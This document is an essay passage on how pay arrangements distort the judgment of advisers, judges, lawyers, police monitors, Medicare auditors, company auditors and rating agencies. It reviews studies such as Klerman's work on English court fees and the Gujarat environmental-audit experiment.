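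However, smooth learning does not prevent delay when the adviser bills for time. *The Optimal Level of Consultation* (Zhai, 2025) models an adviser who earns a fixed fee per unit of time and decides at the outset how precise the advice will be. More precise advice costs the adviser nothing to produce, but the most undecided client gets the least precise advice. That client needs information most and will tolerate getting it slowly, while a client who is nearly sure will stay only for more precise advice. With the payoffs of the two-signal example, Zhai's equations imply that a client who starts at 50 percent leaves when she is about 86 percent sure. She has paid 0.27 in fees and is 0.46 better off than without advice. A client who starts at 80 percent gets signals almost twice as precise. Clients keep much of the gain in this model, although the adviser still prolongs the work.

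To do this, the adviser needs to know the client's initial beliefs. Zhai finds that an adviser who cannot observe them offers everyone the same precision, and that clients with firm enough views do not consult at all. Saeedi and colleagues find that when a platform cannot see users' beliefs, users leave sooner but with lower-quality information. A platform should also be more careful when it does not know what users' time is worth. In the two-signal example, a user whose time is worth 2.1 per unit instead of 2 would refuse the slowest message and leave at once. A platform that serves many kinds of users has to give most of them some benefit or lose the busiest ones.

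Users who misjudge their own interests can do worse than the theory predicts. Hébert and Zhong note that the value of information in their model may rest on a user's mistaken beliefs, in which case her gain is zero only by her own estimate. Suppose the user in the example believes her time cost is 1 per unit when it is really 2. Certainty now seems worth the wait, and the platform provides it after 0.69 units of time on average. She thinks she has gained 0.31 but has lost 0.39, so she would have been better off guessing.

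Competition may not protect such users. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025) models an established platform and a new one that both show harmful content because it raises engagement. Some users ignore the harm when they choose which platform to join. Users as a whole are better off in the model when everyone joins the established platform than when some join the new one. The harm comes from content rather than withheld answers, but Knoepfle's result also depends on users who can judge what each sender offers.

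## What happened when judges, lawyers, monitors and claim auditors were paid by the dispute?

In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described early European rulers who settled their subjects' disputes and received a present with each petition. A ruler might delay a case so that the petitioner had to bring another present, and he was likely to give more than justice to whoever brought a large one. He also collected a fine from anyone he found guilty, which gave him a reason to convict. Smith gave no figures, only the general remark that the ancient history of every European country bore witness to these abuses.

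Smith was more specific about the clerks and attorneys of his time, whom most European courts paid by the page. To stop them from spreading a few words over many sheets, the courts fixed the number of lines per page and words per line. The clerks and attorneys then used far more words than they needed, and Smith blamed them for corrupting the legal language of every court in Europe. He did not claim that the padding delayed judgments, so it resembles overtreatment more than prolonging a dispute.

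Smith thought judges could still collect fees. He proposed that the parties pay a fixed sum to a cashier, who would give it to the judges only after they had decided the case. In a court with many judges, each would receive a share in proportion to the hours he had spent on the case. The court would then gain nothing from a longer case, though a single judge could still increase his share by working longer than his colleagues. Smith pointed to the *parlements*, French courts of law that divided their fees by diligence. A judge in Toulouse had a net salary of about £6 11s a year, roughly a footman's wages a few years earlier, and earned most of his income from fees. Smith wrote that nobody seemed ever to have suspected these courts of corruption.

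### English judges and the plaintiff's choice

English judges received a salary and fees until the end of the eighteenth century. In 1797, fees made up 37 percent of the official income of the chief justices of King's Bench and Common Pleas, and 8 to 19 percent for the other common-law judges. *Jurisdictional Competition and the Evolution of the Common Law* (Klerman 2007) examines how the fees affected their decisions.

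Litigants paid a fee at every stage of a case, so judges were paid by the case and also, roughly, by the round. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham accused judges of inventing complicated procedures to collect more fees. But from about 1600 a plaintiff could bring almost any case about property, contract or a civil wrong such as negligence in any of three courts, and a court that wasted plaintiffs' time risked losing them to the other two. Smith believed that this rivalry had made the courts both fast and impartial. Klerman agrees about the speed but not the impartiality, because defendants had no say in which court heard the case.

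Suppose two courts can each choose a rule that favours plaintiffs or one that favours defendants. If both favour defendants, people bring 50 cases and each court hears 25. If either court favours plaintiffs, people bring 100 cases. If only one does, it hears them all, so the other has to follow, and each then hears 50.

The courts may drift toward plaintiffs even when this reduces the total number of cases, for instance because people take more care to avoid being sued. Suppose two courts split 100 cases equally under the defendants' rule, but there would be only 60 cases under the plaintiffs' rule. A court that switches alone goes from 50 cases to 60. Once the other court follows, each has 30, but neither can go back alone without losing all its cases. Klerman proves that this drift occurs as long as each small step toward plaintiffs eliminates less than half of the cases.

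Under contract law, courts could make a borrower repay a loan twice if he had forgotten to get a written receipt or have the bond cancelled. He could ask Chancery, a separate royal court, to stop the lender's lawsuit. Chancery charged the borrower for the petition and then charged the lender, who had to answer it. Chancery restrained the other courts, but it also earned fees by giving defendants grounds for a second case. A dispute over one loan could therefore bring fees to two courts, even if each worked quickly.

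To test the theory, Klerman compared decisions before and after a 1799 statute that took fees away from most judges. He used leading contract and tort cases cited in three modern books. Plaintiffs won 69 percent of the 302 cases decided between 1600 and 1798, and 57 percent of the 203 decided between 1800 and 1872.

The change was less sudden than the averages suggest. Plaintiffs won only 54 percent of the leading cases from 1775 to 1798, when judges still took fees, and 56 percent in the quarter-century after the reform. Klerman attributes the early fall largely to nine King's Bench decisions from the 1790s, all cited in the same book. A comparison of ordinary reported cases was inconclusive. The plaintiffs' success rate fell from 56 percent in 1798 to 40 percent in 1800 in King's Bench, but rose from 54 to 60 percent in Common Pleas. Ordinary cases may be a poor test, because once lawyers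 know that a rule has changed, they settle the cases it makes easy. There is moderate evidence that judges favored the party that brought them business, and no sign that they dragged cases out.

Judges may want more cases even when they earn no fees. Klerman and Reilly (2016), in *Forum Selling*, argue that some modern American judges seek cases to gain prestige, help the local economy or win re-election. In their main example, judges in the Eastern District of Texas attracted patent lawsuits by bending procedure in favour of plaintiffs. A few such judges can have a large effect, because plaintiffs file a disproportionate share of cases in their courts.

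### Hourly fees and contingency fees

An American lawyer who represents an injured person usually works for a contingency fee, a percentage of what the client recovers. According to Stanford Law School's *Are Contingency Fees Competitive?*, the share is usually 33 to 40 percent, and a lawyer whose client recovers nothing earns nothing. If pay influences lawyers, those who bill by the hour should accept weaker cases and take longer to settle them than those who work for contingency fees.

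In *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation* (2003), Helland and the economist Alexander Tabarrok tested both predictions on two sets of data. They compared American states in 1992, and medical malpractice claims in Florida before and after a law limited contingency fees. The state comparison used a difference-in-differences test, which compares gaps between groups so that fixed differences between them do not distort the result. As predicted, hourly fees encouraged low-quality suits and increased the time to settlement.

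*Two Cheers for Contingent Fees*, a 2005 monograph by Tabarrok and Helland, found that restricting contingency fees increased the time to settlement by 22 percent, according to a summary in The Legal Examiner, a legal news site. The monograph's explanation, which matches the stalling model, is that a contingency lawyer who realises a case is weak has no reason to spend more unpaid time on it. In an excerpt that the site reprinted, Tabarrok and Helland expect such lawyers to tell clients bad news earlier than hourly lawyers do.

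The weak point is Tabarrok and Helland's assumption that more lawyers charge by the hour when a state limits contingency fees. In *More on Contingent Fees* (2005), Tabarrok compares these limits to a ban on tips, which would raise waiters' wages. He stands by the finding that the limits lead to more dropped cases and slower settlements, but concedes that something other than a shift to hourly fees could explain it. In *fees of the assumption* (2005), Giacalone quotes the legal commentator Walter Olson, who doubted that lawyers would simply switch. Giacalone adds that injured clients rarely negotiate, because the lawyer presents a standard contract at the highest percentage the law allows.

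A limit on fees could also slow settlements by changing which cases lawyers accept. If small claims no longer pay, lawyers may take only the large ones, which take longer. This would fit the monograph's finding that awards were more than twice as high in states with limits as elsewhere. It fits less well with the increase in dropped cases, since choosier lawyers should have fewer cases to drop. The studies therefore give fairly good evidence that limits on contingency fees slow settlement, but weaker evidence that hourly billing is the reason.

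### Class actions

In a class action, one lawyer sues on behalf of many people whose individual claims are small. The members do not choose the lawyer and have too little at stake to watch the work closely, so a lawyer who stalls risks almost no future business. A judge must approve the fee. Some courts award a share of the settlement, while others use the lodestar method, in which the judge multiplies the lawyer's hours by the usual local rate. Courts adopted the lodestar method partly to prevent lawyers from accepting a poor settlement for the class in return for a large fee. Helland and Klick (2006), in *The Impact of Attorney Compensation on the Timing of Settlements*, asked whether the method leads to delay instead.

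A lawyer who expects to be paid by the hour should keep negotiating until just before the trial and then settle. A trial would add more paid hours, but losing it would forfeit the fee for all the earlier ones. Let S be the fee earned so far, L the additional fee for the trial and p the chance of winning. A lawyer who cares only about income and does not mind risk will go to trial only if

p × (S + L) > S

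If the chance of winning is one half, a trial is worth the risk only if it brings in more than all the work before it. In the data, negotiations averaged 896 days and trials 9.5 days. Not every day of negotiation involves billable work, but a trial would still rarely meet that condition.

Helland and Klick studied 407 class actions that four federal district courts closed between 1992 and 1994. To estimate whether each lawyer expected hourly fees, they used how often judges at the same court office calculated fees by hours. Where judges never did so, cases were more likely to settle when the trial was still far off. This tendency weakened as hourly fees became more common, and the model predicts that in a court that always uses them, settlement becomes more likely as the trial approaches. They conclude that lawyers who expect hourly fees systematically delay settlement.

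This is more direct evidence of prolonging than the studies of fee limits, but the main estimate is imprecise and statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Its coefficients also imply that the pattern reverses only where judges use hourly pay in more than about 56 percent of cases. Only one court office in the data exceeded that figure, at 59 percent, so the prediction for a court that always pays by the hour extends well beyond the data. The courts were also not a random sample.

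Hourly lawyers can also bill for unnecessary work without keeping a case open longer. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *To Rein in Costs, Get Insurance Defense Lawyers Under Control!* (2021) cites researchers who found, in a Cato Institute book on malpractice lawsuits, that insurers' lawyers were billing more hours on apparently similar cases. The same researchers found no evidence that claims were staying open longer or settling at a later stage. The centre, an advocacy group, blames unnecessary billing, which would be overtreatment or overcharging. An insurer that hires lawyers repeatedly can easily see how long a case has been open, but it is much harder to judge whether a memo needed six hours or ten.

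### Settling too early

Conversely, critics of contingency fees complain that these lawyers give up too soon. *Contingency Fee Conflicts*, by Calandrillo, Deliganis and Brocato, gives the example of a client who has a 60 percent chance of winning $100,000 at trial. The lawyer takes a third of any recovery and pays the $15,000 cost of the trial.

After the lawyer's share, the trial is worth $40,000 to the client on average, so she should refuse any settlement below $60,000. The trial is worth $5,000 to the lawyer, which is 60 percent of $33,333, minus $15,000. A $15,000 settlement would also pay the lawyer $5,000. The lawyer therefore does better by settling for any amount between $15,000 and $60,000, even though the client would do better on average by going to trial.

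The defendant in the example thinks the plaintiff has a 40 percent chance of winning and would spend $20,000 on a trial, so it could reasonably pay up to $60,000 to avoid one. Nearly every settlement the defendant would accept is therefore worth less to the client than the trial. This assumes the client does not mind risk and can wait for the money. A client with medical bills may sensibly take less, and the law leaves the final decision to her. But she relies on the lawyer to tell her what the case is worth, and Calandrillo and colleagues argue that a lawyer can make a trial sound like a bad bet without saying anything false.

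The evidence that contingency lawyers settle for too little is weaker than the theoretical argument. In one study, Terry Thomason examined workers' compensation claims in New York. Claimants with contingency lawyers settled more often than those without a lawyer and received less when they did, but they received more if the claim went to a hearing. This is what one would expect if lawyers settle for too little, but people may also be more likely to hire a lawyer when their claim is in trouble. Thomason also acknowledged that the fees were not purely contingent, since the state's compensation board may have regulated them.

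In another study, Andrew Rosenfield looked at more than a hundred class actions and found that lawyers earned more from settlements than from trials, although trials involve more work. He thought the most likely explanation was that lawyers had accepted less for their clients in exchange for higher fees. Calandrillo and colleagues also point out that only 4 percent of American tort cases ended in a trial in 2005. That figure doesn't prove that lawyers put their own fees first, because trials are expensive for both sides and most cases would settle even if every lawyer acted perfectly for the client.

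Polinsky and Rubinfeld (2001) show in *A Note on Settlements under the Contingent Fee Method of Compensating Lawyers* that a contingency lawyer could also demand too much and settle too rarely, so theory does not entirely support the critics either.

All of this complicates the finding that cases settle faster under contingency fees. Faster settlement could mean that lawyers stall less, or that they accept poor offers. To find out which, a study would have to compare what clients received after fees in similar cases. Awards are higher in states that limit contingency fees, but this could just as easily reflect larger claims as better settlements.

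### Police monitors

When the US Justice Department finds that a police force has repeatedly violated people's rights, it may sue the city and agree on a consent decree, a list of reforms that a judge enforces. An outside monitor checks the city's progress and reports to the judge, who decides when the oversight ends. The city pays the monitor until then.

*Who Monitors the Consent Decree Monitors* (Griffith, 2021), an editorial in a magazine for police officers, describes two cases of police oversight that ran far beyond schedule. Oversight in Los Angeles began in 2001 and was meant to last five years, but ended in 2013. Oakland's began in 2003, was also planned to last five years, and was still running eighteen years and ten police chiefs later. Anne Kirkpatrick, a former Oakland chief, said the monitor had a million-dollar yearly contract and asked, "Where is the incentive to find you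 in compliance?"

Her question identifies a real incentive. The monitor earns another year's fee if the city fails, strongly influences whether it does, and can usually cite some incomplete reform. But oversight may last long for other reasons. Police forces change slowly, and officers may resist the reforms. Kirkpatrick had led one of the forces under review, so she was not a neutral witness. Judges also prolong oversight, even though their salaries don't depend on it. Griffith reports that Los Angeles had reached 70 percent compliance when the judge extended the decree in 2006, and that the judge ordered a further transition period when the city asked for relief in 2009. Neither case shows that a monitor reported a failure that had not occurred.

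Oakland's oversight came from a private civil rights lawsuit, but the complaint about monitors' pay applied equally to the Justice Department's decrees. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Announces Results of Monitor Review* describes the rules the department announced in 2021 for future decrees. They include an annual cap on monitors' fees and fixed terms that a judge can renew only after an evaluation. Within five years, the court must hold a hearing where the city can show its progress and ask for the decree to end. A lead monitor can no longer serve on two monitoring teams at once.

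In the stalling model, some of these rules discourage stalling, but one may encourage it. In the model's first example, a cap that lowered the fee per round from 100 to 60 would halve the gain from stalling, from 552 to 276, but some incentive would remain because each extra year would still bring another fee. Evaluations and hearings give the judge more chances to notice a monitor who is stalling. The ban on a second team may increase stalling, because it removes other work that would make a monitor less inclined to prolong the present job. The U.S. Department of Justice adopted the ban to address a problem other than delay, the impression that monitoring had become a "cottage industry".

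Griffith would replace monitors with salaried government lawyers, who earn far less and gain nothing from an extension. He admits some people would object to giving the government so much control. Because the Justice Department sued the city, its lawyers would also be judging compliance with their own side's demands.

The new rules have barely been tested. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department moved to abandon its decrees with Louisville and Minneapolis, which judges had not yet approved. Some older decrees also ended that year, including Seattle's, which dated from 2012. The length of Seattle's decree does not show whether its monitor worked slowly, and a change in federal policy is not evidence about monitors' incentives. Isolating the effect of pay would require comparing similar cities, some that paid their monitors a yearly fee and others that paid a fixed sum for the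 whole job.

### Medicare's recovery auditors

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays most claims and checks some afterwards. Private firms called recovery audit contractors search for payments that Medicare should not have made. The government chooses these auditors, unlike company auditors, whose clients are the firms they examine. The contractors receive a share of the money involved, usually between 9 and 12.5 percent under the original national contracts. They also earn a fee for finding underpayments.

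Many disputes concerned short hospital stays. An auditor would decide that the hospital could have treated the patient without admitting them, which would have cost Medicare less. Whether an admission was necessary depends on what the doctor knew at the time, so an auditor paid for each finding could decide doubtful cases against the hospital.

A hospital that disagrees can appeal through several levels, and the third is a hearing before an administrative law judge. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in 2016 that third-level appeals rose from 41,733 in 2010 to 432,534 in 2014. The government attributed the tenfold rise to causes including the recovery audits, its other efforts against improper payments and a greater readiness among hospitals and other providers to appeal. The total includes appeals that did not involve recovery auditors.

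Hospitals have a reason to contest even correct findings if an appeal costs little compared with the payment at stake, so an appeal does not prove that the finding was wrong. In 2014 Medicare offered to pay hospitals 68 percent of the value of disputed short-stay claims if they dropped their appeals. The offer reduced the backlog but did not establish which findings were correct. Hospitals also sued over the long waits, and in 2018 a federal court ordered the government to clear the backlog by the end of the 2022 fiscal year.

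The programme has a clawback, which requires a contractor to return its fee if the hospital wins at any level of appeal. This reduces the gain from a doubtful finding but often leaves it profitable. For example, a contractor might spend $100 on a review and earn $600 by challenging a $6,000 payment. If hospitals appeal half of these findings and win 60 percent of the appeals, the contractor loses the fee 30 percent of the time and still gains $320 on average. Even if hospitals won every appeal, it would gain $200 on average, because they appeal only half of the findings. It would lose money only if it had to return more than five in six fees.

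The clawback therefore depends on hospitals challenging bad findings. It works best for large hospitals with appeals staff and worst for small providers that would rather repay than appeal. It also depends on the appeals system, which was already overwhelmed.

The timing of payment also matters. Under the early contracts, a contractor could collect its fee soon after Medicare recovered the money and might have to return it years later. The government then tried to withhold the fee until after the second level of appeal, much as Smith had wanted judges to be paid only after they had decided the case. CGI Federal, one of the contractors, sued. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the proposed terms violated procurement rules because they departed from normal commercial practice. The court did not rule on whether late payment would make auditors more careful.

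Contracts that Medicare awarded in 2016 kept the percentage fee but added quality measures. Contractors have to be accurate at least 95 percent of the time and are expected to lose fewer than 10 percent of first-level appeals. They also have to wait 30 days before sending a finding for collection, so that the hospital can dispute it informally. These terms make it riskier to issue many weak findings, because a contractor that performs badly may be allowed to review fewer claims. However, contractors still earn the full fee on any finding that nobody contests.

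The hospitals' complaints are weak evidence of whether the programme was worthwhile. *Monitoring for Waste* (Maggie Shi, 2024) compared neighbouring hospitals that faced very different rates of review because they were on opposite sides of a border between audit regions. Each dollar that Medicare spent on the audits saved the government $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from deterrence, as hospitals provided less of the care that auditors might reject. Shi found no evidence that this harmed patients, which suggests that most of the care avoided had little value. Hospitals' administrative costs rose, mainly at the beginning, when they invested in ways to check whether an admission was justified.

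This is strong evidence that pay per finding can produce useful oversight, but it does not show that individual findings were sound. Hospitals would also become more cautious if auditors sometimes rejected legitimate admissions, and the government would record the result as savings, so the programme could show a high return despite over-finding. To measure over-finding directly, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of the auditors' findings, including those that hospitals never appealed.

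### Which distortions the record supports

The best evidence that pay prolonged disputes comes from hourly billing, especially in class actions, where clients can hardly supervise their lawyers. Medicare's auditors had the incentive and opportunity to find too many improper payments, but the number of appeals cannot show how often they did. Police monitors are suspected of prolonging disputes, but this has not been established.

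| Payee | Form of payment | Likely distortion | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court clerks and attorneys in Smith's time | By the page | Padding | One observer's account |
| English judges before 1799 | Salary plus fees | Favouring plaintiffs | Moderate; leading cases shifted, ordinary ones were unclear |
| Class-action lawyers | By the hour | Prolonging | Some; the estimate is imprecise |
| Other plaintiffs' lawyers | By the hour | Prolonging, weak lawsuits | Some; the studies infer the form of pay from fee limits |
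| Contingency lawyers | Share of the recovery | Premature closure | Clear incentive, thin data |
| Police monitors | Yearly contract | Prolonging | Suspicion only |
| Medicare recovery auditors | Share of the disputed payment | Over-finding | Clear incentive, many appeals, unknown error rate |

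## What do company audits and credit ratings show about who pays?

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must hire an outside auditor to check its accounts, and a company that sells bonds usually pays a rating agency to grade them. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out that companies hire, pay and can fire their auditors, although the auditors are supposed to represent other people. A reviewer whom the client can dismiss gains by settling questions in the client's favour, not by prolonging them. An auditor who keeps objecting holds up the accounts and may lose the contract, so one who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to approve them.

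Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep that client for ten more years. If refusing to approve bad accounts raises the chance of dismissal by 30 percentage points, refusing costs the auditor $3 million on average. Approving them costs nothing unless someone finds out. If the chance of that is 2 percent, the penalty must exceed $150 million to outweigh the $3 million. Consulting work that earns another $1 million a year from the same client would double both figures. The auditor would lose no income by refusing if the client could not dismiss it.

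### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, soon after correcting years of overstated profits. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) puts the correction at $650 million. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Documents that congressional investigators released in 2002 describe a February 2001 meeting where Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They talked about its risky accounting and about fees that might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Soon afterwards, Andersen took Carl Bass, an in-house accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods, off the account after Enron complained about him.

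A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Collapse is about the worst penalty an auditor can face, but the risk of it had not made Andersen strict with Enron. One likely reason is that Andersen had thousands of clients and could survive losing Enron, while the career of the partner in charge depended heavily on that one account.

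Enron was one of several large audit failures. Moore and colleagues note that Waste Management, another Andersen client, had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and that US regulators found Andersen had conspired to hide the true figures. WorldCom, also an Andersen client, later cut its reported profits by $9 billion. PricewaterhouseCoopers settled fraud charges over its audit of Tyco. These cases establish that large auditors can fail badly, but the cases became famous because the audits failed, so we cannot use them to estimate how often auditors favour their clients.

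### Bias without dishonesty

Most auditors say their judgment is independent, and Moore and colleagues think most of them mean it. The researchers describe "moral seduction", in which the pressure to please a client builds so gradually that professionals slant their conclusions without noticing. Accounting rules make this easier because they often allow more than one answer. An auditor who accepted an optimistic estimate last year, for example, would have to contradict that judgment to reject a similar one now.

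In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether the client's identity affects professional judgment. They gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five short cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for a potential investor in the company. Both groups judged whether the company's accounts complied with accepted accounting principles. Those working for the company approved the accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor.

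Imagining a different client was enough to change the auditors' verdicts, even though no money depended on the answers and nobody had to defend them. The effect was modest. When the auditors gave their own figures for the disputed items, the two groups differed in the same direction, but not by a statistically significant amount. The auditors also had reason to be unusually careful, because all of them had recently come from Andersen and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

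In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played buyers, sellers and their advisers in the sale of a fictional company. Each adviser gave a public valuation, then a private one that only the experimenters saw. Advisers earned $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. The private valuations still favoured the adviser's own client, which suggests that the advisers believed their public valuations. A larger reward might have made them try harder to be accurate.

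If the bias is unconscious, threats of punishment will reduce it less than the calculation above implies, because people who think they are being fair don't believe they have done anything punishable. For this reason, *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* criticises regulators for treating the problem as deliberate corruption.

The accounting scholar Mark Nelson responded to the 2006 paper by urging people to trust the profession and collect more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Not all the data available then favoured reform. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied companies in financial distress and found no significant link between the fees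 an auditor earned from other services and its willingness to warn that the company might fail. This is evidence against a special danger from consulting, but it is less informative about the audit fee itself, because every auditor in the comparison stood to lose that fee.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

By 2000, consulting and other services had become the main source of profit for the largest accounting firms and brought in up to 70 percent of revenue at some of them, according to *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*. That June, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, proposed to ban auditors from selling several of these services to audit clients. Moore and colleagues report that the large firms lobbied against the plan and sharply increased their political donations. Members of Congress then pressed the SEC to accept a much weaker rule. Under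 it, auditors could keep consulting, and companies only had to disclose what they paid for each kind of work.

After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act prohibits auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. It makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, so the managers who prepare the accounts no longer choose who checks them. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish violations.

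Moore and colleagues considered the act's independence rules largely cosmetic. Auditors could still sell tax services to their clients, and the company being audited still paid the auditor. The partner leading an audit had to change every five years, but the firm could stay, and a new partner who lost the account would disappoint the same employer. In the earlier calculation, the ban on consulting lowers the profit at stake and inspections raise the chance of exposure. Independent directors can still dismiss a strict auditor, though they may be slower to do so than managers.

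The same paper describes a cycle in which an industry wins favourable rules while the public takes little notice, goes too far, suffers a backlash when people lose money, and recovers its influence once the anger fades. The SEC's retreat in 2000, the act of 2002 and the SEC's easing of its independence rules in 2020 fit this pattern. But almost any history of tightening and loosening would fit it, so the match is weak support for the theory.

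### The current review of auditor independence

US regulators are again reconsidering auditor independence rules. In May 2026 the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said the PCAOB should revise or rescind the independence rules it adopted as a temporary measure more than two decades earlier. "They don't need their own rules," he said, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026). Hohl thinks some of the PCAOB's rules conflict with the SEC's.

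Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, denies that he wants weaker auditor independence standards. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports his reasons for reviewing the rules. Private equity firms are buying into accounting firms, and companies and auditors are adopting AI. Large multinationals also complain that the rules leave them no choice of auditor, because only a few firms are big enough to serve them and some of those sell them other services. Hohl thinks that having a choice of auditors protects investors. However, more choice also makes it easier for a company to replace a strict auditor.

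The Dig's *Auditor independence*, a critical newsletter article by a former employee of two large accounting firms, points out that Hohl and the chairman of the PCAOB are both retired partners of EY, one of the four largest firms. It also notes that the PCAOB's rules ban auditors from providing tax services to public audit clients for contingent fees. An auditor paid a share of a tax saving would have a direct interest in accepting that saving when it checked the accounts. It is unclear whether rescinding the rules would allow such fees again.

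None of these changes is final. The Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026) reports that Hohl laid out three steps in July: new answers to common questions, work with the PCAOB to align the two sets of rules, and possibly a revision of the SEC's rules. He expected no rule proposal before 2027. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists an independence proposal that its staff are preparing for the first quarter of 2027.

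The PCAOB has also been revising its rules on how audit firms check the quality of their own work. Its June 2026 proposal would have ended a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate those checks (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The board adopted amendments in September, and they take effect on December 15.

### The Gujarat experiment

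A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat took the choice of auditor away from the company, which none of the American reforms did. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the experiment, which tested a different arrangement with the help of the state's pollution regulator.

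Under the old system, the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could bar an auditor who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but the next auditor also needed the plant's approval, so rotation did not remove the incentive to be lenient. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. That was less than it cost to take the samples, which suggests that some auditors invented their readings.

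The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. In 2009 and 2010, the researchers put 233 randomly chosen plants under the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool raised for the study. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees.

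Under the new system, technicians from engineering colleges also repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited plants of this kind, so they were not competing with the auditors for work. In the second year, an auditor's pay depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed the same.

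Near the end of the second year, the researchers arranged back-checks at plants under both systems. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. In the back-checks, 59 percent exceeded it. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a plant would pass without its results looking suspiciously good.

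| Measure | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Assigned auditor, central pool and back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks placed there | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and back-checks, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | About 0.09 too low |

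False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, although auditors under the new system still reported too many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they also reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. The difference therefore cannot be due entirely to better auditors joining the new system.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to be statistically significant. The dirtiest plants improved most, which is consistent with the regulator saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. The share of readings within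 the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system made the average reduction larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The companion report by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, describes a second intervention, in which extra teams roughly doubled government inspections, from two to four per plant each year. The regulator cited more violations, but the preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. More inspections evidently did not have the same effect as changing the auditors' incentives, perhaps because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

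The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment does not show which rule produced the effect. Each would probably be weak alone. An assigned auditor whose work nobody checked could take the higher fee and still invent readings or accept a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would win business despite the back-checks. Even an honest auditor could not afford to take all the samples at the old market price.

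Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the first season, before the accuracy bonus existed, so the other changes must have mattered. Their reported readings then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The timing makes the bonus a likely cause, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so something else could have caused the jump. Higher fees alone are a poor explanation for the higher readings, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest work cost an auditor 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the new system paid only 21,000 more.

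The experiment is strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when the client cannot choose them and someone checks their work. It is less informative about unconscious bias, since many of the old readings look fabricated. It may also be hard to repeat in accounting, because two honest accountants may disagree about what a loan is worth, and no one can settle the question by measuring again, as a technician can with a chimney. Research money funded the central pool, and a permanent scheme would probably have to charge the plants. Charging them need not bring back the old problem, as long as a plant could neither pick its auditor nor withhold the fee.

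### From investors to issuers

Investors once paid credit rating agencies for their ratings. John Moody began selling his railroad bond ratings to investors in 1909, and other agencies followed. They graded bonds by the risk that the borrower, called the issuer, would fail to repay. On today's most familiar scale, AAA is the safest grade and anything below BBB is "junk". Moody's started charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

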